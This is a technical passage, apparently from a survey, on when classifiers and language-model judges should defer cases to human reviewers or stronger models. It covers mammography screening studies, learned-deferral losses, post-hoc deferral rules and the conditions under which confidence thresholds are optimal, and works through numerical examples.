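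PRAIM provides good evidence that the program as a whole did not reduce detection in ordinary use. It provides weaker evidence about the deferral rule, because radiologists read every examination and could overrule both labels. Eisemann and colleagues calculated the effect of leaving the examinations labelled normal unread. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program. Twenty cancers would have been lost, far fewer than the 204 found through the safety net. But this calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well, and it cannot include cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed. Those will appear only in two to three years of follow-up, which should also show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were real cancers.

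The study also used the same thresholds for every radiologist, and compared using the program with not using it. It therefore cannot show whether other thresholds, or a rule fitted to individual radiologists, would have done better.

A randomised trial avoids the problem of radiologists choosing their cases. Sweden's MASAI trial covered more than 105,000 women, according to Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026). A program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, which makes the trial closer to a test of deferral, but it still compared one complete system with standard screening.

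### Language models that pass on comparisons

Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Strong judges are expensive. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-6 at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, even at low reasoning effort. Jung and colleagues proposed starting with a cheap judge and using stronger judges as the reviewers. A comparison goes to a stronger judge only if the cheap judge's confidence is below a threshold, and the system gives no verdict if the strongest judge is not confident either.

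To measure confidence, they prompt the judge up to five times, each time with examples of different people's preferences, and average the probabilities. They set the thresholds with the step-by-step method described above, using 500 comparisons labelled by people and δ = 10%. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated, but the results are still a useful test of the guarantee. The table shows how often each method reached 85% agreement with people across 1,000 random splits of a set of real chatbot conversations.

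| Method | Coverage | Splits that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from observed agreement | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold from the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Choosing the threshold from observed agreement failed almost half the time, while using the upper bound met the 90% guarantee. In the three-judge system, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments. The guarantee also held when the labelled and test comparisons came from different sets of chatbots.

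Two successors change the confidence score. Badshah and colleagues run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the two probabilities, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. If a judge gives the same answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, and the comparison counts as uncertain. On one benchmark, with a 10% limit on errors, a judge with 7 billion parameters could decide 24.6% of comparisons, and one with 70 billion 54.3%.

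Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, combine the votes of several LLM judges and send uncertain comparisons to people. They limit errors as a share of all comparisons, including those sent to people. If the limit is 10% and the LLM judges decide half of the comparisons, up to 20% of their verdicts could be wrong.

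None of these thresholds accounts for which cases the next judge gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that sending uncertain cases to another judge often saved money. On seven test sets, it matched the best language-model judge tested for less than half the cost. But it often added little accuracy, because the judges tended to be wrong on the same cases. On one set of chatbot answers, the combined system was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that on prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge tested was close to chance but still confident. A stronger judge could not have helped there, and a confidence threshold would have sent on few of the errors.

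## How learned deferral models the reviewer

A rule that accounts for the reviewer's mistakes needs estimates of both m(x), the probability that the reviewer is right on case x, and s(x), the probability that the classifier is right. Methods differ in how they estimate these probabilities and in whether they also adapt the classifier to the reviewer.

### The optimal rule

As noted earlier, deferring case x pays off when the reviewer advantage exceeds the review cost c:

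m(x) − s(x) > c.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag) proves this for reviews with no cost, and *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) gives the version with a fixed review cost c. Under a review budget, the operator sends the cases with the largest reviewer advantage first and stops when the budget runs out or the advantage falls to c.

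The rule amounts to a confidence threshold of m(x) − c, which varies with the reviewer's skill, whereas Chow's rule uses a single threshold. The doctor in the earlier melanoma example diagnoses 97% of dark lesions correctly and 50% of pale ones. If c is 0.03, the classifier should keep a dark lesion only if its own chance of being right is at least 0.94, and a pale one only if that chance is at least 0.47.

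### What the training records contain

Each training record contains the case, its true label and this reviewer's decision. The label and the decision need separate sources, because if the reviewer's own reading served as the label, the reviewer would always appear to be right. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest that, for chest X-rays, the label come from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the decision from another radiologist who took no part in that consensus.

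Most methods use only whether the reviewer's decision matched the label, not which wrong answer the reviewer gave. Training produces a classifier and a deferral rule. The rule has to work from the case alone, because the system applies it before the reviewer sees the case.

The reviewer may have information that the classifier lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist who can read the patient's medical history, while the classifier has only the X-ray. The history then affects the deferral rule only through m(x), which averages over everything the reviewer might know about patients with similar images.

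Suppose an image fits two diagnoses almost equally well, so the classifier is right with probability 0.55. For 80% of patients with such images, the history helps and the radiologist is right with probability 0.90. For the other 20%, the history doesn't help and the radiologist is right with probability 0.55. So m(x) is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.83. The rule sends all these images to the radiologist, including the 20% for which review gains nothing, because the images don't show which patients have a useful history.

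Extra information is also the only way for a reviewer to beat an ideal classifier, one that uses the true class probabilities. If the reviewer has only the same image, their probability of being right is a weighted average of the class probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them. A positive reviewer advantage therefore means that the reviewer has extra information or that the classifier is less than ideal. Better training can remove only the second kind of advantage. If a radiologist starts reading from home without access to patients' notes, estimates of m(x) based on the old records will be too high.

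### Comparing two estimates

The simplest design estimates s(x) and m(x) with separate models and picks whichever is higher. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) introduced this compare-confidence rule for photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose retinal damage from diabetes. A neural network graded the images. Two smaller networks then used its internal representation of each image to predict how likely the doctors and the main network were to be wrong. The researchers ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions and gave the main network those on which it was predicted to do best relative to the doctors. On about 5% of the test images, the doctors had a lower probability of error than the network.

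The network that modeled the doctors learned to predict whether their grades disagreed, which is only a proxy for error. An image that misled every doctor in the same way would count as easy. The network also describes doctors in general. Later versions train it on whether a particular reviewer was right.

Raghu and colleagues also let the doctors' accuracy depend on effort. If the network grades half of the images, the doctors can grade each remaining image twice in the same total time, and two grades may be more accurate than one. The reviewer advantage on an image then depends on how many other images go to review.

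The comparison works only if both estimates are calibrated. For example, if the reviewer's accuracy is correctly estimated at 0.90, but the classifier gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.85, the rule keeps a case it should defer.

This method can be confused with confidence-based rejection because some papers use similar names for the two. Mozannar and Sontag label this method "Confidence" in their results, although it uses reviewer data. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* uses "Conf" for a threshold on the classifier's confidence, which uses no reviewer data. Mozannar and colleagues test both methods and call them "CompareConfidence" and "SelectivePrediction", respectively. When a paper reports that its method beats "confidence", the baseline may therefore be another form of learned deferral.

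### One network that classifies and defers

Mozannar and Sontag instead train one network with an additional output, "defer". The system defers when this output is higher than the output for every class. Counting the errors of the classifier and reviewer together gives a loss that jumps between values, so training uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for it. Let q_y be the network's output for the true class and q_defer its output for deferring, with all outputs adding up to 1. Let u be 1 if the reviewer was right on the case and 0 otherwise. The surrogate loss is

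−ln q_y − u ln q_defer.

If the reviewer was wrong, only the first term remains. This is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and raising q_y leaves less probability for "defer". If the reviewer was right, the loss rewards probability on both the true class and "defer", which must share the same total. For that case alone, the loss is lowest when each is 0.5.

Over many similar cases, the weight on class k averages to its true probability pₖ, and the weight on "defer" averages to m(x). The ideal outputs are therefore pₖ/(1 + m(x)) for class k and m(x)/(1 + m(x)) for "defer". The "defer" output is highest exactly when m(x) exceeds every pₖ, which is the optimal rule when reviews are free. The table applies these formulas to the two lesions.

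| Lesion | s(x) | m(x) | Output for the likelier class | Output for "defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Keep |
| Dark | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.49 | Defer |

The abstain-class loss described earlier has the same form, with the constant 1 − d in place of u. Replacing that constant with the reviewer's record turns rejection into learned deferral.

The ideal output for "defer" is never above 0.5, because m(x) is at most 1, but a real network's output can be higher. The formula for recovering m(x) is q_defer/(1 − q_defer), so an output of 0.6 gives a probability of 1.5 that the reviewer is right. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 photographs, Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found estimates above 1 on 39.4% of test images. The decision to defer can still be correct, since it depends only on which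 output is highest, but the estimate can't be used to subtract a review cost or tell a doctor the risk of error.

Their one-vs-all loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the case belongs to it, and adds another question about whether the reviewer will be right. The estimate of m(x) therefore always lies between 0 and 1. On average, it differed from the observed share of right answers by 3.01 percentage points, compared with 7.58 for the earlier loss with its estimates capped at 1. However, the class probabilities no longer add up to 1. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, later traced the earlier loss's invalid estimates to its symmetric treatment of "defer" and the classes. They proposed an asymmetric loss that keeps the softmax and gives valid estimates.

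Another weakness appears when the network is too simple to represent the ideal outputs. Suppose the reviewer was right, and the network gives 0.98 to "defer" and 0.01 to the true class. The system makes no error, but the surrogate loss is 4.6, nearly all of it for failing to classify a case that the classifier will never decide. Mozannar and colleagues replace the loss with

−2 ln(q_y + u q_defer),

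which is only 0.02 here. When the reviewer is right, the network can choose either the true class or "defer" without penalty. This loss is "realizable-consistent": if some classifier and deferral rule of the permitted kind make no errors together, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The two older losses lack this guarantee.

Even with this guarantee, a good classifier and deferral rule can still be hard to find. Mozannar and colleagues also prove that when each has a straight boundary, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair even slightly better than guessing, although an error-free pair exists. (The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, differ, as is widely believed.) In their experiments, ordinary training still reached zero training error on data of this kind. They left open whether the new loss also leads to the optimal rule when the network can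 represent any function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it does, and Mao and colleagues (2025) developed losses with both guarantees for several reviewers.

A classifier trained this way may be very inaccurate on the cases it defers. That matters if the reviewer is unavailable or sees the classifier's prediction. Mozannar and colleagues therefore allow a second term in the loss that rewards classifying every case correctly.

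### Adding deferral afterwards

Joint training can make the classifier underfit when reviews have a cost. In the version that Narasimhan and colleagues analyse, a review cost c adds a term to Mozannar and Sontag's loss that slightly rewards every class, including the wrong ones. With L classes and a case that the reviewer always gets wrong, the ideal output for class k becomes (pₖ + c)/(1 + Lc). Mozannar and Sontag's original version avoids this problem on cases that the reviewer gets right. If there are 100 classes and c is 0.1, a class that is certain to be right has an ideal output of only 0.10, and each of the others has 0.009. Such small gaps are hard to learn from limited data, and on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell even on the training images as c rose. With several reviewers, the classifier can underfit even when reviews have no cost, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026). *Beyond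 Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* uses separate terms for the class probabilities and for each reviewer's accuracy, so the loss is lowest only when all these estimates are correct.

Narasimhan and colleagues leave the review cost c out of the classifier's training. Their first method, threshold correction, trains a network to estimate the class probabilities and m(x), then defers when the reviewer's estimated advantage exceeds c. This is the compare-confidence rule with a review cost added and, usually, one network for both sets of estimates. The operator can change c without retraining. The method's loss exceeds that of the optimal rule by at most a weighted sum of the average errors in the two sets of estimates.

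Their other method freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral rule. Each training case adds a weight of 1 to deferring if the classifier was wrong. It also adds c to keeping, plus 1 if the reviewer was wrong. For the dark lesion with c = 0.03, the average weights are 0.10 for deferring and 0.06 for keeping, so the rule defers. For the pale lesion they are 0.40 and 0.53, so it doesn't. This method only has to learn which option is better, not two accurate probabilities, but it needs retraining when c changes. Both methods inherit any weakness in the classifier.

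*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, from May 2026, also leaves the classifier unchanged. It extends the idea of an ideal mix, in which cases with a low expected loss become more common. The classifier and the reviewer each have an ideal mix, and the rule defers cases that are sufficiently more common in the reviewer's. If L(x) and R(x) are their expected losses and λ is the same for both, the ratio of the classifier's share to the reviewer's is proportional to

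exp((R(x) − L(x))/λ).

A threshold on this ratio is a threshold on the difference in expected loss, which is the optimal rule again.

Because the expected losses are unknown, the method trains a small network to distinguish two weighted copies of the training data. If the loss only counts errors and λ is 0.5, a case has weight 1 in the classifier's copy if the classifier was right and 0.14 if it was wrong. Weights in the reviewer's copy depend in the same way on whether the reviewer was right. A case that only the reviewer got right therefore has more weight in the reviewer's copy, and the network learns to associate similar cases with that copy. The operator can later move the threshold to defer more or fewer cases.

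This practical version departs slightly from the optimal rule when reviews have a cost. An advantage of 0.07 gives a ratio of 0.94 if the classifier is right 90% of the time, but 0.90 if it is right half the time. A threshold between those ratios would defer only the harder case. The paper shows that using a different λ for the classifier and the reviewer can remove the discrepancy. The reviewers in its experiments were other neural networks, whose errors may be easier or harder to predict than a person's.

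### Two sources of gain

Learned deferral can reduce errors by choosing better cases for review. Joint training can also improve the classifier where the reviewer is weak, while making it worse on cases the reviewer handles well. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary. The reviewer is always right on the larger group. Separating the classes in one part of that group takes a complicated boundary, and in another part it takes extra information that the reviewer has. A straight boundary works well for the smaller group, but it differs from the one that minimises errors across both groups.

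The table uses invented numbers for 600 cases in the larger group and 400 in the smaller one, which the classifier always decides.

| Classifier trained for | Who decides the larger group | Errors in larger group | Errors in smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | Classifier | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Both groups | Reviewer | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Smaller group | Classifier | 300 | 20 | 320 |
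| Smaller group | Reviewer | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Sending the right cases to the reviewer removes 180 errors, and retraining the classifier for the smaller group removes another 60. The retrained classifier makes 320 errors when tested alone, up from 260. The compare-confidence rule and post-hoc deferral can't remove the additional 60 errors, because they use a classifier trained without regard to the reviewer.

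Joint training does not obtain it automatically either. Mozannar and Sontag's loss still rewards classifying cases that the reviewer gets right, so they weight that part of the loss by α. In simulations of two such groups, joint training beat the compare-confidence rule only with α = 0, which removes that reward. The loss is guaranteed to lead to the optimal rule only with α = 1.

The second gain shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible. If the classifier can represent any function, its best answer on each case is the most probable class, whoever the reviewer is. Charusaie and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight boundaries in a plane, it is 3. They prove that for any VC dimension D, some combination of data and reviewer exists for which training the classifier before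 the deferral rule, rather than together, raises the joint error rate by at least 1/(D + 1). This bound is 25 percentage points for a straight boundary in a plane, but only about 0.1 points when D is 1,000. It describes a worst case, but the gap also shrank in their experiments with larger neural networks. An organisation with a large pretrained network therefore has less reason to retrain it for each reviewer, though it may still gain from better choices about which cases to defer.

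### The cost of learning about a reviewer

Joint training in its basic form needs the reviewer's decision on every training case. A hospital with 100,000 labelled X-rays but one radiologist's readings of only 2,000 could instead train the classifier on all the X-rays and the deferral rule on the 2,000. Charusaie and colleagues found that, when most cases had no reviewer decision, this approach worked better than joint training on only the cases with reviewer decisions. The hospital could also use the 2,000 readings to predict where the radiologist would err on the other 98,000 X-rays, then train jointly on everything, as Mozannar and Sontag did with photographs.

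The hospital can also choose which images the radiologist reads. Charusaie and colleagues keep a set of models that fit the reviewer's record so far, and ask for decisions only where those models disagree. In theory, cutting the final error rate from 10% to 1% then takes roughly twice as many readings, compared with about 200 times as many under their bound for randomly chosen cases. But the smaller figure assumes that the case itself fully determines whether the reviewer errs, which is unlikely for people. (Other methods borrow from colleagues' records.)

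Deferral also needs more data than rejection does. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the error of a jointly trained system includes an extra term for learning where the reviewer errs, and it reduces to a bound for rejection if the reviewer never errs. A radiologist who is wrong on 5% of cases makes about 50 errors in 1,000 records, or five for each of ten equally common kinds of image if the errors are evenly spread. If the radiologist got 90 out of 100 images of one kind right, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so 100 images are too few to reliably distinguish an advantage of 3 percentage points from none.

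With so few errors, a flexible deferral rule can easily learn chance patterns, as Sun and colleagues suspected in their X-ray study. One method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* scores each training case as 1 if only the classifier was right, −1 if only the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise, then fits a model to these scores. It did well in several tests but failed badly in one with a specialist reviewer, possibly because of overfitting, according to the paper.

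Overfitting in the classifier can also make the deferral rule fail. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a loss based on the one that Madras and colleagues proposed, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on its training images had fallen to zero while the reviewer's loss stayed the same. Post-hoc methods can avoid this by fitting the deferral rule to cases that the classifier did not train on.

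## Which patterns of reviewer error make confidence enough

A model of the reviewer can improve on a confidence threshold only if it changes which cases go to review. For some patterns of reviewer error, both methods pick the same cases, so the extra data and modelling don't improve the results.

### When both rules put cases in the same order

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when confidence-based rejection and learned deferral agree. It studies cascades, in which a small model answers the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger model. The larger model takes the reviewer's place, and the same mathematics applies when the reviewer is a person.

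Confidence-only deferral starts with the cases where s(x), the classifier's chance of being right, is lowest. The optimal rule starts with the cases where the reviewer advantage, m(x) − s(x), is largest. Suppose that of any two cases, the one with the lower s(x) always has the larger advantage. Then both rules send the same cases at every review budget. To see why this makes confidence optimal, write the expected number of right answers as

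Σ s(x) over all cases + Σ [m(x) − s(x)] over the cases sent to review.

The first sum is the same for every rule. If exactly K cases go to review, the second sum is highest when they are the K cases with the largest advantage, which under this condition are also the K with the lowest s(x).

The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 cases and two possible reviewers. The classifier alone would get 570 + 200 + 90 = 860 right on average. Reviews are free, so c = 0.

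| Cases | s(x) | Even reviewer, m(x) | Advantage | Uneven reviewer, m(x) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 250 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 150 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The even reviewer meets the condition. Sending this reviewer the 400 least certain cases gives 930 correct answers, and no rule can do better, because the reviewer is less accurate than the classifier on the other 600.

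The uneven reviewer does not meet it. If the operator has time for 150 reviews and uses them all, confidence-only deferral sends the 150 cases with confidence 0.60 and gets 852.5 right. Sending 150 of the cases with confidence 0.80 would give 875. The confidence-only result is worse than the classifier alone (860) or the reviewer alone (889.5), even though the classifier's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

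*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, no fixed rule for combining several agents' calibrated predictions is reliable in every setting unless it effectively always follows the same agent. An agent that states a probability of 0.95 may be right 95% of the time overall, but much less often on the cases where the rule relies on it.

Jitkrittum and colleagues call their condition necessary and sufficient, but they prove only that it is sufficient. The condition is slightly stricter than it needs to be. If a reviewer is exactly 5 percentage points better than the classifier on every case, any order of sending cases to the reviewer is optimal, including the order by confidence.

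### How fast the reviewer may get worse

The condition is easier to check if the reviewer's accuracy depends only on s(x), so that m(x) = g(s(x)) for some function g. For two cases with s₁ < s₂, the less certain one has the larger advantage if g(s₁) − s₁ > g(s₂) − s₂, which is the same as

g(s₂) − g(s₁) < s₂ − s₁.

So g can rise with s, but its slope has to stay below one. Reviewers may do worse on cases that are hard for the classifier, provided their accuracy falls more slowly than the classifier's. In the table, the classifier's accuracy falls by 20 points between the 0.80 group and the 0.60 group, while the uneven reviewer's falls by 35, a slope of 1.75. If this reviewer were right on 75% of the hardest group, their accuracy would fall by only 15 points. The advantages would then be 0.02, 0.10 and 0.15, and confidence would rank the groups correctly.

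An operator has a confidence score rather than s(x) itself. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) gives a version of the condition for cascades of language models that uses this score. The average advantage among cases with a given score must not rise as the score rises. This version also covers faults in the score. If the classifier is overconfident about some kind of case, as can happen when the data change, confidence is not enough even if the reviewer's accuracy is constant.

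Bouchard also allows the cost of a review to vary, in which case confidence is enough only if the advantage per unit of cost falls as confidence rises. For example, a radiologist might need six minutes for a hard image with an advantage of 0.24 and two minutes for an easier one with an advantage of 0.10. An hour of review then removes 2.4 errors on the hard images and 3 on the easier ones. If the budget is set in hours instead of cases, the radiologist should review the easier images first.

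To check the condition on real models, Bouchard tested every pair of eight language models on five sets of questions. On smoothed curves, the more expensive model's advantage fell or stayed level in 71% to 99% of the steps from one confidence level to the next, depending on the question set. When Bouchard took the most useful pair on each set and divided the unsmoothed advantage by its cost, the result fell or stayed level in only 53% to 63% of steps. The overall trend was still downward for all five pairs, although Bouchard regards this as noisy evidence.

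### A single threshold needs less

The ordering condition guarantees the best result at every budget, which is more than an operator with one fixed threshold needs. If reviewers have time for every case but each review costs c, the optimal rule sends them every case with an advantage above c. A confidence threshold does the same if the cases with an advantage above c are exactly those below some confidence level. As confidence rises, the advantage then crosses c only once, from above to below.

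A reviewer might be right on 75%, 97% and 93% of cases in the groups with s(x) = 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, respectively. The advantages are then 0.15, 0.17 and −0.02, so the ordering condition fails, and an operator with few reviews should use them on the middle group. But if reviews are free and unlimited, the operator should send both of the less certain groups to review, and can do so with any threshold between 0.80 and 0.95.

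*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term "switch-point" for the confidence at which a person and an AI are equally accurate. The person should decide below it and accept the AI's answer above it. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a single threshold is optimal if a small model's error rate never rises with its confidence score. Both results assume that the reviewer, whether a person or a larger model, is equally accurate at every level of confidence. Even without that assumption, a single threshold is enough if the two accuracy curves cross only once.

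A limited budget moves the crossing point. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that the optimal rule then sends the reviewer the cases whose advantage exceeds a level t, which depends on the budget. In the last example, t is between 0.15 and 0.17 if the budget covers only the middle group. As confidence increases, the advantage rises above t and then falls below it again, so no single confidence threshold can select the right cases.

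The uneven reviewer in the table does worse than the classifier on the 150 cases the classifier is least sure of, and better on the other 850. If reviews are free and unlimited, the classifier should keep those 150 cases and send the rest, which gives 897 right answers. A rule that sends every case below a confidence threshold can do no better than sending all 1,000, which gives 889.5.

### The most that modelling the reviewer can add

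Reviewers may also be better at some cases than at others with the same s(x). Let g(s) now be the average of m(x) over all cases at level s. A rule that uses only s cannot tell these cases apart, so sending one of them gains g(s) − s − c on average. The best such rule sends them if this is positive, which gains E[max(g(s) − s − c, 0)] per case, where E is the average over all cases. A rule that knows m(x) decides each case separately and gains E[max(m − s − c, 0)]. The most that modelling the reviewer can add is therefore

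V = E[max(m − s − c, 0)] − E[max(g(s) − s − c, 0)].

V is never negative, and a level of s contributes to it only if m(x) is above s + c for some cases at that level and below it for others. Differences in the reviewer's accuracy therefore matter only when they change which cases should go to the reviewer. Suppose s = 0.80 and c = 0. A reviewer who is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 80% of the other half adds nothing to V, because the classifier is no more accurate than the reviewer on either half. If the reviewer is instead right on 100% of one half and 70% of the other, the average is still 85%, but V is 0.05 because the classifier should keep the second half.

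The formula assumes unlimited reviews and compares the full model with the best rule based on s, which may not be a simple threshold. V is zero for the uneven reviewer because the rule that sends the 850 most certain cases to review uses only s. To find that rule, an operator needs the reviewer's average accuracy at each confidence level, but not a model of which individual cases the reviewer gets wrong.

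In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) studied a similar gap in yes-or-no decisions based on a predicted probability, such as whether to order a biopsy. They proved that the best rule using only the prediction is to recalibrate it and compare it with a threshold set by how bad each kind of error is. The remaining loss comes from cases that share a prediction but have true probabilities on opposite sides of the threshold. The same variance in true probability among cases with the same prediction can cause a large loss or none, but a high enough variance guarantees some loss.

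The same argument works for reviewers. At a level where g(s) is above s + c, modelling the reviewer adds at least

Var(m) − (1 − g(s))(g(s) − s − c),

where Var(m) is the variance of m(x) among the cases at that level. With g = 0.85, s = 0.80 and c = 0, the second term is 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. Modelling must therefore help if the standard deviation of the reviewer's accuracy is more than about 9 percentage points. The reviewer with accuracies of 100% and 70% has a standard deviation of 15 points, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.015. (The actual gain is 0.05.)

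### A specialist and a replacement

Now suppose a specialist reviews the batch of 1,000 cases. At each level of confidence, the specialist is always right on half of the cases and right on 80% of the other half.

| Cases | s(x) | m(x) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| 125 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
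| 75 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

Like the even reviewer, the specialist averages 90% accuracy at every confidence level, so confidence-only deferral with a budget of 400 reviews again gets 930 cases right. A rule tailored to the specialist sends all 150 cases at 0.60, the 125 at 0.80 that fall within the specialism, and 125 of the 300 such cases at 0.95. It gets 936.25 right.

Without a budget limit, the tailored rule would send 575 cases and get 945 right. The extra 15 right answers match the formula, which gives V = 0.085 − 0.070 = 0.015 per case. They all come from the group at 0.95, the only group where knowing the specialism reverses a decision. In the other groups, the specialist is at least as good as the classifier on both halves, so a 20-point difference between the halves doesn't change the decision.

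If the specialist leaves and the replacement has the opposite strengths, the rule tailored to the old specialist gets only 886.25 right with 400 reviews, while confidence-only deferral still gets 930. The loss of 43.75 is seven times the earlier gain of 6.25, so the tailored rule is worth using only if the chance of such a reversal is below one in eight. Exactly opposite strengths are an extreme case, but the tailored rule also does worse than confidence-only deferral with an even reviewer, getting 911.25 right.

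Feedback on recent decisions can reduce this risk. Mou and Wynn trained deferral models that receive feedback on whether the reviewer's decisions were right, then changed the reviewer's behaviour without retraining the models. When the reviewer's accuracy dropped temporarily, the feedback helped more if the drop was larger. The feedback has to be recent because old results are a poor guide to a reviewer whose accuracy is changing. In practice, a system gets this feedback only on the cases it sends to review.

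### Patterns of reviewer error

Each row of the next table compares two cases, using invented numbers. Confidence-only deferral sends the less certain case to the reviewer first, which is right in three of the six rows.

| Pattern | Less certain case | More certain case | Which to review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | s = 0.60, m = 0.90 | s = 0.85, m = 0.90 | Less certain |
| Mild shared difficulty | s = 0.60, m = 0.75 | s = 0.85, m = 0.92 | Less certain |
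| Severe shared difficulty | s = 0.60, m = 0.55 | s = 0.85, m = 0.92 | More certain |
| Specialist in the more certain kind of case | s = 0.60, m = 0.50 | s = 0.85, m = 0.98 | More certain |
| Less certain case that no one can resolve | s = 0.50, m = 0.50 | s = 0.85, m = 0.92 | More certain |
| Extra information that settles 40% of cases | s = 0.60, m = 0.76 | s = 0.85, m = 0.91 | Less certain |

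**Constant error.** Kotte (2026) proves in *UCCI* that a threshold on calibrated confidence is the cheapest way to reach a target accuracy if the larger model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. Kotte tested this assumption on a cascade that extracts details such as the camera and lens from photo-library searches. The larger model's F1, which combines missed and wrong details into a score from 0 to 1, was 0.928 on the queries sent to it and 0.932 on all queries.

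Despite the similar averages, the larger model is better at some kinds of detail than others. In Kotte's results, it scores 0.98 on focal lengths and 0.86 on lenses, while the small model scores 0.96 and 0.68. The larger model's score therefore falls by 12 points and the small model's by 28, a slope of about 0.43. (Elsewhere the paper gives a smaller gap between the two models on lenses, but the slope would still be below one.) These are averages by kind of detail, not by level of confidence, but they suggest that the cascade works because the difficulty is only mildly shared. Kotte warns that a threshold may not be optimal where queries that are hard for the small model are also disproportionately hard for the larger one.

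**Shared difficulty.** Bouchard derived a formula for how much shared difficulty reduces the benefit of deferring by confidence. Let a be the classifier's accuracy and b the reviewer's. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the classifier's confidence for its own answers, and A₂ the AUROC of the same confidence score for the reviewer's answers. Compared with sending the same number of cases at random, deferring by confidence raises accuracy by

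a(1 − a)(A₁ − ½) − b(1 − b)(A₂ − ½),

averaged over all shares of cases sent, from none to all. With a = 0.80 and A₁ = 0.85, the first term is 5.6 percentage points. If a reviewer with 90% accuracy makes errors unrelated to the classifier's confidence, A₂ is 0.5 and the whole gain remains. If A₂ is 0.75, the gain falls to about 3.4 points.

A good ranking of the classifier's own errors is therefore not enough. Bouchard showed this with simulated confidence scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 for the model's own answers. Some depended only on whether the model was right, while others depended as much as possible on how many of the other seven models got the question wrong. The table gives results for the first model in cascades of up to three models.

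| Question set | AUROC for later answers, own errors only | Gain over random, in points | AUROC for later answers, shared difficulty | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.79 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 5.3 | 0.89 | −0.1 |

On the last three sets, deferring cases at random would have been better than deferring by confidence. The simulation is deliberately extreme, and difficulty is often shared less strongly between real models. *Predicting on the Edge* (2022) found on several datasets that larger models improved most on the examples where the small model was least certain, and did not improve on a large fraction of examples.

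When several people share the reviewing, m(x) should be their average accuracy on a case, not the accuracy of their combined opinion. If six of ten radiologists read an image correctly, the majority is right, but a radiologist picked at random is wrong 40% of the time. Okati and colleagues similarly prove that, for numerical predictions, replacing individual readings with their average gives a biased estimate of the loss.

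Jitkrittum and colleagues describe an extreme specialist who is almost always right on one group of cases and no better than chance on the rest. If the classifier is least certain about the cases outside the specialism, confidence-only deferral sends the specialist exactly those cases. But specialism can help confidence-only deferral if the reviewer specialises in the cases the classifier finds hard. The reviewer's advantage over the classifier then falls faster as confidence rises than it would if the reviewer were equally accurate on all cases.

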